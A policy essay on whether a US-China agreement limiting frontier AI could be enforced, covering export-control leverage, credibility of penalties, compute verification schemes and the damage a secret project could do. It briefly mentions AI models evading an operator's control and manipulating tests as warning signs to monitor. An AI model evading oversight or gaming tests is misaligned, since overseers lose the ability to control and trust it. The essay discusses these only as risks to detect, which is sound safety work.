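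In October 2025 Beijing announced much broader export controls. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, but shelved it when he made the truce in South Korea, and both governments suspended their newest export controls for a year. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the tariff threat as "never credible". Beijing had found a way to make Washington back off from economic pressure within three weeks.

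The same thing could happen after a breach of an AI limit. Suppose Washington can do 40 units of damage to China, but Beijing's retaliation would do 15 units of damage to the United States, and the president values stopping one more Chinese model at 10. Carrying out the threat would leave the United States 5 units worse off, and Beijing can work that out. The president might still act to keep later threats credible. The United States would be in a stronger position if it had stockpiled magnets and metals before the agreement started.

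Tightening controls doesn't always bring retaliation. The November 2026 rule took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the meeting was still warm, with a brief hug, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is too early to tell whether Beijing will retaliate. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the relationship.

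### Would pressure bring China to sign?

McGuire argues that China will not accept or keep a serious limit while it thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear American reprisal. He would close every gap in the export controls, a step he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a grave threat and might welcome an agreement that restrained it even modestly. He thinks they would also be more likely to comply, because better American models would help Washington detect and punish violations. He rejects both letting China catch up and hoping for goodwill, and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came nine months before the first US-Soviet agreements of this kind.

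The arms control record gives this only partial support. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf 2020) examines the treaties that people usually credit to American strength. US defence spending rose 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, but the talks that led to the START treaty made no progress during that rise, and the Soviets walked out in 1983 when new American missiles reached Europe. They came back in 1985, the year Gorbachev took power. Woolf thinks the change of leader mattered at least as much as the weapons. The American missiles may well have helped, since without them the Soviets had little reason to trade away their own, but they weren't enough on their own.

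Woolf's clearest case of bargaining from strength is START II, which the United States negotiated in less than a year with a Russia in financial and political trouble. The treaty would have eliminated all land-based missiles with several warheads, the core of Russia's arsenal. It never took effect. Russia's parliament delayed it for years, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government that accepts a treaty because it is weak may abandon it when it can.

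Goldstein and Salib's objection is hard for McGuire to answer. They think Beijing will never accept being fixed in second place, and a ceiling agreed when the United States was two years ahead could do that. Chinese leaders might prefer to spend those two years building their own chips. McGuire could say they would do that anyway, and he may be right, because Beijing is already pursuing self-reliance. A longer lead would also make it safer for the United States to slow down, but it would give Washington less need for an agreement and China less reason to believe Washington would keep one.

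McGuire's plan also has a problem with L, the difference between how other countries treat China when it cheats and when it complies. Suppose access to American chips is worth 20 to China. If the United States promises access in return for compliance, China loses 20 when it is caught cheating. If the United States has already cut off every chip and intends to keep it that way, China loses no more access by getting caught. McGuire wants the two governments to leave export controls out of their safety talks, so Chinese negotiators could not win any relief there. Pressure might persuade China to negotiate, but to keep it compliant afterwards, the United States would have to restore some access and be able to take it away again.

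### Can the pressure last?

American policy on chips has changed direction several times in two years. In August 2025, according to Bauerle Danzman, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 for a 25 percent share. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the H200 nearly six times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could sell to China before. Just before the announcement, prosecutors had arrested two businessmen in an H200 smuggling case. In January 2026 officials stopped refusing such sales by default and began to judge each one separately. The November rule then tightened controls on rented chips.

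Commercial interests are part of the explanation. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) compares the present with the Cold War. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, so technology companies were reluctant to anger it. By 2024 businesses paid for 75 percent and the government for 19 percent, and several leading chip companies had come to depend on Chinese customers. Bauerle Danzman reports that Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025.

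Smuggling weakens the controls further. Rhodium Group describes an American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power. The Commerce Department reportedly paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the office in charge. The department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after the story had leaked. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during the scandal, but the company reinstated him on 23 November, NPR reported. On 3 December he told senators that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News.

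*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of the Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet bloc, suggests that such leaks are normal. It recounts how Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviets machinery that helped make their submarines quieter. Even so, a Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it obtained, and Chinese companies are good at it.

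The greatest long-term threat to this leverage is China's own chip production. Rhodium Group projected how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on sales, smuggling and rental | 17 times | 5 times |

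If total American compute is the same in every case, strict controls would cut Chinese compute by about 70 percent when China's own chip production is slow, but by only 40 percent when it is fast. So if Chinese chipmakers did well, the threat of cutting off chip sales would be much weaker by 2030, and an agreement that relied on it would need other penalties by then. Beijing is trying to make that happen sooner. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies noted reports that Chinese authorities would restrict purchases of some of the chips that Washington had just agreed to sell.

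### Does open politics make punishment less credible?

Business lobbying gives democracies another reason to avoid punishing violations, besides the political ones Wallop described. Rhodium Group expects Washington's policy to be muddled, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation and technology executives move in and out of the president's favour. All of this happens in public, so Chinese officials can learn from American newspapers how much support a threat has.

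The political scientist James Fearon argued the opposite in 1994. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down looks weak to voters and may lose office. Foreign governments know this, so they should take a democracy's public threats more seriously than a dictator's. Later research has cast doubt on this argument. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to retreat from, and that voters care more about the result than about consistency. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) re-examined the record of military threats and found no good evidence that democracies' threats succeed more often.

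Congress can make a penalty harder to avoid by requiring it in law. In 1985 it barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying it while they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. In 1990, after the Soviets had left, Bush stopped certifying it and the aid ended. Presidents had delayed the penalty for five years by declining to find a violation, and Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in 1998.

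An AI law of this kind would be more credible if it didn't leave the finding to the president alone and the companies that stood to lose had less reason to fight it. Bloomfield and Gordon propose pairing stricter export controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. The credits would weaken those companies' opposition, though critics would call them a handout to some of the world's richest companies. Federal Reserve researchers found that chip controls had cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, and businesses facing losses on that scale will lobby against the next cut-off unless somebody compensates them.

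## Can an agreement work without good faith?

The United States could spy on China or threaten its trade with or without an agreement. An agreement could add China's help in showing that it complies, in return for the same help from the United States. Neither government would have to trust the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) plans for a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who cheats unless they might get caught. The proposals differ mainly in how much a country would lose if it faced such an adversary.

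### Exchanges that cost little if the other side cheats

Suppose the United States and China promise to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and China hides one. The United States is then roughly where it would have been without the promise, except that it may have sent some warnings of its own. Beijing would learn little from many of those, because incidents at American companies often become public within months. But a Chinese warning might be the only way Washington ever heard of an accident in China, so the difference in openness favours the United States in this case.

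Nobody can check that a country has reported every incident. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a weaker check, a joint review after an incident. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The format is borrowed from existing talks in which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. A review wouldn't uncover a hidden accident, but engineers could question the other side's explanation of a known one. The governments could start now, since none of this needs new technology.

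Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. The two countries would share what they learned about emerging threats and about tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading an operator's control.

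The main danger in such exchanges is that a method for finding a dangerous ability may also help someone build it. Sheehan would probably share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to use their judgement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable topics. Joint work on verification would also make a later limit easier to check.

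Under Sheehan's plan, American officials would talk with their Chinese counterparts, without inspecting laboratories, to judge whether the Chinese side understood a risk and had worked on it. That is harder to fake than a promise. But a government can understand a risk and still race, so these talks couldn't support a limit by themselves, and Sheehan concedes that the approach might be insufficient. The talks could still correct the assumption, likely held on both sides, that the other has abandoned safety altogether.

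### Opening American laboratories first

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) starts with the companies that the US government can already regulate. Evaluators from an outside group such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Government supervisors already work inside some banks. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators in this way and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

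Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law was an obstacle. In November Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Coordination with authoritarian governments is the last and least developed part of the plan, though Amodei doesn't insist on a strict order. Evaluators could start work right away, but Amodei has no comparable method for checking a Chinese laboratory.

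Opening American laboratories to evaluators before Chinese ones would widen the imbalance in one respect, because breaches by American companies would be more likely to be discovered while nothing changed in China. But an evaluator's presence doesn't slow a company down much. The United States would fall behind only if its companies also agreed to slow down and China's didn't, and it could delay the slowdown until China agreed to one too.

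A bigger problem is that the evaluators might not reassure Beijing. METR is American, and its staff could not vouch for classified work at the Pentagon. Chinese officials would learn more from evaluators they had helped to choose. Washington could therefore require American laboratories to admit evaluators immediately, and offer Beijing some of the findings once Chinese laboratories admitted evaluators on similar terms. Inside access also creates a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit anyone who has it.

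Regulating AI at home would also show negotiators which rules an outsider can check. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that allow independent audits. If American auditors found a rule impossible to apply in the United States, negotiators would have little reason to propose it to China.

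### Agreeing in advance when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and on what they would slow or pause when those signs appeared, rather than set a permanent speed limit. The signs could include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and an unusual increase in chip use.

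Outsiders could observe only one of these signs, chip use, and only imperfectly. A company would see the others first and might have a lot to lose by reporting them. Embedded evaluators would help inside a laboratory, but Wagman points out that they don't solve the problem between rivals. Researchers would also have to work out how to measure each sign, and the two governments would have to agree on what level would trigger a pause.

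A limit would probably affect the United States first. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, and each country must pause when its own models reach a certain level. American companies would stop while Chinese companies continued for seven months, and the lead would disappear without anybody cheating. The two governments could instead agree that both would pause when either country's models reached the level. That would preserve the lead, but Beijing would have to stop its companies because of an American measurement. It would reasonably ask to see the evidence, and the Americans would have to reveal something about what their best model could do.

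### Checking what the chips are doing

A binding ceiling needs stronger checks. Baker and colleagues divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a data centre's declared work was what its owner said it was. They also have to confirm that no large group of chips is doing undeclared work, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Their scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users would escape the intrusion. It has six layers:

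| Layer | What it would check | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records that the chips keep of their own work | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Technical problems remain, and analysis needs a trusted set of computers |
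| Whistleblower programmes | What staff report | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | What staff say under questioning | Nearly ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | What spies, hackers and intercepts reveal | In use, though other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensors would make it possible to compare the chip time a data centre uses with the chip time its owner declares. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, but the owner's declared jobs add up to only 6 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, the missing 1.2 million chip-hours could have supplied about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a small fraction of a 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling, but if 200 other data centres had similar gaps, the total would come close to it.

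The owner might also declare a false job that used the right number of hours. Inspectors could guard against this by rerunning random parts of the declared job on computers they trusted and comparing the results. To pass this check, the owner would have to produce code and data that gave the right results. Baker and colleagues list detecting convincing fakes among the unsolved research problems.

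Repeating a job normally means handing over the code and the model, which are just what a company wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, propose a way round this:

1. Hardware in the data centre computes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that depends on the code, data and model but doesn't reveal them. If anyone changes the originals, the string no longer matches.
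2. The owner later sends the originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and continue to guard.
3. Computers there recalculate the string. A match shows that the owner has supplied the real material.
4. The computers run the agreed tests, such as whether the training run stayed below the ceiling, and release only the answers.

Both countries would inspect the hardware at each end and monitor it for tampering. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments, but each country might distrust the other's chips. Nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A separate device on the network cables could be much simpler, and the two countries could make it together in an older kind of factory.

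The Oxford group judges that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years to spread, because companies would first have to make and sell the new chips. These estimates allow for fast progress in training methods and for training spread over many small sites, but they assume that governments want the system to work.

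The prototypes so far are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, published in August 2026 by the hardware firm amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with a method for recomputing their work. Lucid Computing is testing verification devices on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the devices, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is more informative than a demonstration by the builder. Amodo sells engineering in this field, so its account is likely to be optimistic.

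Chinese and Western researchers together published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November. The paper discusses how to turn broad aims into specific claims that somebody can check, and considers three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. The joint authorship is encouraging because Beijing is unlikely to accept a system that only Americans have designed.

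### A draft treaty with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has gone furthest by drafting a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Companies could keep using their existing models but couldn't train another on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

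The draft would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to keep them in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cheat who wanted to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would need nearly 400 chips and would have to hide a much larger purchase.

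Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and mandatory reports, and would track new ones from the factory. They could demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, declared or not. A technical body would coordinate the checks under a council whose first members were the United States and China. Each country could also verify compliance for itself.

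Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically good enough if governments adopted it today. This is compatible with the Oxford group's view because the two are describing different systems. The draft treaty begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. The Oxford group wants a method that even an intelligence agency could tolerate, which will take longer to build.

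The research rules are the weakest part of the draft. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, since better methods can make up for less compute. Inspectors would find breaches largely through interviews and whistleblowers, which both work badly where people fear prison. The group admits that its treaty would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information, and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. It thinks the treaty is worth these drawbacks because it considers the risk from superintelligence so large, but readers who doubt that risk will find them excessive.

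### Why inspection may cost a closed state more

Inspectors who can find a forbidden training run can also find other secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

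For example, suppose that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.5, as in the simple model with a gain and a loss of 10. An open state might safely accept inspections with a 0.7 chance of detecting cheating, while a closed state might feel unsafe above 0.4. The closed state then couldn't accept inspections strong enough to deter cheating, even if it intended to comply.

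Coe and Vaynman give several reasons why the safe level would be lower in a closed state. Where a free press reports on the economy and the armed forces, and private firms run the sites, inspectors learn little that isn't already public. A government that controls the press may be hiding economic weakness, corruption or quarrels among its officials from both its own people and foreigners. Its army may also run the sites and help keep the government in power.

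Iraq shows how an agreement can fail without good faith. Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors at his palaces and at the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman think he was protecting himself, but officials in Washington took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

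If an AI treaty lets governments refuse inspections without a penalty, a government that is cheating will refuse them. If the treaty counts every refusal as a violation, an honest government with other secrets to protect will look guilty. The treaty could instead give the suspected state a few days to offer other proof, such as power records or a visit by inspectors from a neutral country, before a refusal counted against it.

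Open states have resisted inspection as well. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material had become. American AI companies would worry instead that an inspector could copy their training methods and models, which are probably worth more to a rival than China's are to the United States, and so help China catch up. It's hard to say whether inspection would hurt China more because it is closed, or the United States more because it is ahead. Both countries could reduce the harm by keeping AI data centres away from military and intelligence sites.

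The 1987 missile treaty partly solved this problem. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. A neutral data centre that released only test results would apply the same idea to AI.

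A trusted third party could also inspect both sides and report only whether each complied, though both would have to believe it was competent and had no spies on its staff. Vaynman argues in a later book that rivals who expect deception sometimes accept intensive verification as a calculated risk, particularly when domestic politics makes the future uncertain. That is some reason to have workable plans ready, since both governments may be uninterested until there is a change of leaders or a crisis.

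### Combining imperfect checks

An inspection system doesn't need any single check to be very good. Suppose network taps, power meters and a whistleblower programme each have a 0.3 chance of catching a forbidden run. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The chance that at least one catches it is about 0.66, which is enough to deter cheating when g and L are both 10.

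Real checks aren't independent, because a competent cheat looks for a method that defeats all of them at once. A hidden data centre with no taps, no meters and a small, loyal staff might do that. Suppose half of all attempts to cheat use such a site, where none of the three checks can work. In the other half, each check has a 0.6 chance of success. Each still has a 0.3 chance overall, but the combined chance is now

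0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.47

Cheating is again slightly worthwhile. A fourth device on the declared chips would add almost nothing, because the checks already catch nearly everyone who cheats there. The inspectors would do better to spend their money on finding hidden sites. Even a 0.2 chance of discovering those sites would raise the overall chance of detection to 0.57.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags an honest data centre 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so about 14 percent of the time. Without an agreement, an intelligence agency would then have to decide whether to accuse somebody. Inspectors working under an agreement could first ask for the logs or visit the site, which would probably resolve most false alarms.

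### How much of the lead could a secret project take?

Even undetected cheating can do only limited damage in a given time. Suppose both countries agree to pause for 12 months. American companies stop, but a secret Chinese project continues at 20 percent of normal speed because it has few chips and has to stay hidden. It makes 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months of progress, so the American lead shrinks by that much.

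Whether the United States could tolerate that depends on how far ahead it is. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. A seven-month lead would fall to 4.6 months and a four-month lead to 1.6. At 20 percent of normal speed, China would need almost three years to close a seven-month gap.

Recent estimates mostly fall within that range. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. DW puts China "just a few months" behind. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might put Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

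The size of the US lead also depends on which tests are used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. On 35 tests selected by Moonshot, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Four to nine months seems a fair estimate of the current lead, though unreleased models on either side could make the true gap larger or smaller.

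The calculation could be wrong if the secret project used its own models to speed up its research beyond 20 percent of the old normal speed. If it ran at 20 percent for four months, 40 percent for the next four and 80 percent for the last four, it would make 0.8 + 1.6 + 3.2 = 5.6 months of progress. A seven-month American lead would shrink to 1.4 months, and a four-month lead would be gone.

A one-month lead doesn't always represent the same difference in ability either. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training have improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lead is therefore about eight points at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one.

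On the other hand, an American pause might slow China down too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America through smuggled chips, distillation and spying. If much of their progress comes from copying American models, it should slow when no better American models appear. Chinese companies could keep learning from the existing models for a while, but they would learn little about how to move ahead. So the 20 percent figure could be too high or too low, and better security at American laboratories would help keep it down.

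### Short terms, matching steps and automatic penalties

Negotiators can also limit the damage from cheating by keeping the agreement short. If it lasts three months and China cheats at full speed throughout, the United States loses about three months of progress at the normal pace and can then refuse to renew. Arms controllers disagreed about a similar choice in 2021, when President Biden extended New START unconditionally for five years. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith about weapons outside the treaty. Russia suspended its participation two years later. A shorter term would have given Washington an earlier chance to ask for more but would have risked losing the limits sooner.

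Very short terms would make an AI limit hard to run. Installing taps and training inspectors could take longer than three months, and companies would keep their next training runs ready to start on the day the agreement lapsed.

The two countries could instead build the agreement in stages, each doing its part only if the other did too. They might begin by exchanging lists of their largest data centres and checking them against their own satellite photographs. They could then put taps on a few racks, open one whole site to inspectors, and pause training for a month. A country that cheats at an early stage gains little and may lose the benefits of all the later ones. If the gain from undetected cheating (g) is 2 and the loss from being caught (L) is 10, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 2/12, or about 0.17, so a 0.3 chance is enough.

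This protection weakens towards the end. By the last stage, the limit covers the most valuable training runs and there are no further rewards to lose, so g is large and L may be small. Negotiators would need to keep some benefits, such as access to foreign chips, dependent on compliance for as long as the agreement lasted.

Automatic penalties could remove the need for Washington to confront a violator, which critics such as Dodge's think tank, NIPP (2026), doubt it would do. Licences to rent American chips, for instance, could expire every month unless inspectors certified that they had received all the access the agreement promised. An American president would then have to act to prevent the penalty, whereas after most arms violations a president had to act to impose one. The inspectors should issue the certificate, not the president, because under the law on aid to Pakistan, presidents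 kept certifying that the country had no nuclear device despite evidence of its weapons programme.

The Financial Action Task Force, where Wagman chaired the risk group, has a penalty that works in roughly this way. Its members, which include the United States and China, assess each other's controls on money laundering. When the organisation lists a country as deficient, foreign banks become more cautious about dealing with it, even if no government imposes a sanction. But the countries it lists are mostly small or middle-sized economies. Banks and governments would find it much harder to treat China or the United States that way.

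Engineers could go further and make chips stop working unless their licence was renewed. Withholding a licence would be a fast penalty, but a false alarm or a hacker could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depended on. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement through such devices. If China were one of them, though, it could veto its own punishment. A sensible compromise would be to make small, reversible penalties automatic, such as a 30-day loss of rented chips, and leave anything more serious to governments.

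### The critics' reply

Critics can fairly answer that rival states have never tested a system like this. The pilots run in friendly laboratories, and nobody with the resources of a Chinese or American intelligence agency is known to have attacked them. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that states could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. AI also changes quickly, so today's ceilings might be useless after five years of work.

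Dodge's objection about political will is harder to answer, because governments could repeal any automatic penalty. A president who wanted to keep selling chips to China could leave the agreement or ask Congress to change the law. Good design may only be able to make inaction more awkward.

The lack of testing is easier to fix. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty went unratified for years, largely because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

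An equivalent experiment for AI could be small. American and Chinese engineers could install taps and meters on a few racks in a third country, run ordinary training jobs on them, and take turns trying to hide a forbidden one. Neither government would have to slow down or reveal a valuable model. The experiment would give both a measured detection probability for declared chips to replace the invented 0.3, though it would not measure detection at hidden sites. The nuclear treaty took effect 16 years after it was signed, so the two governments should run the trial before anyone needs to rely on a limit.
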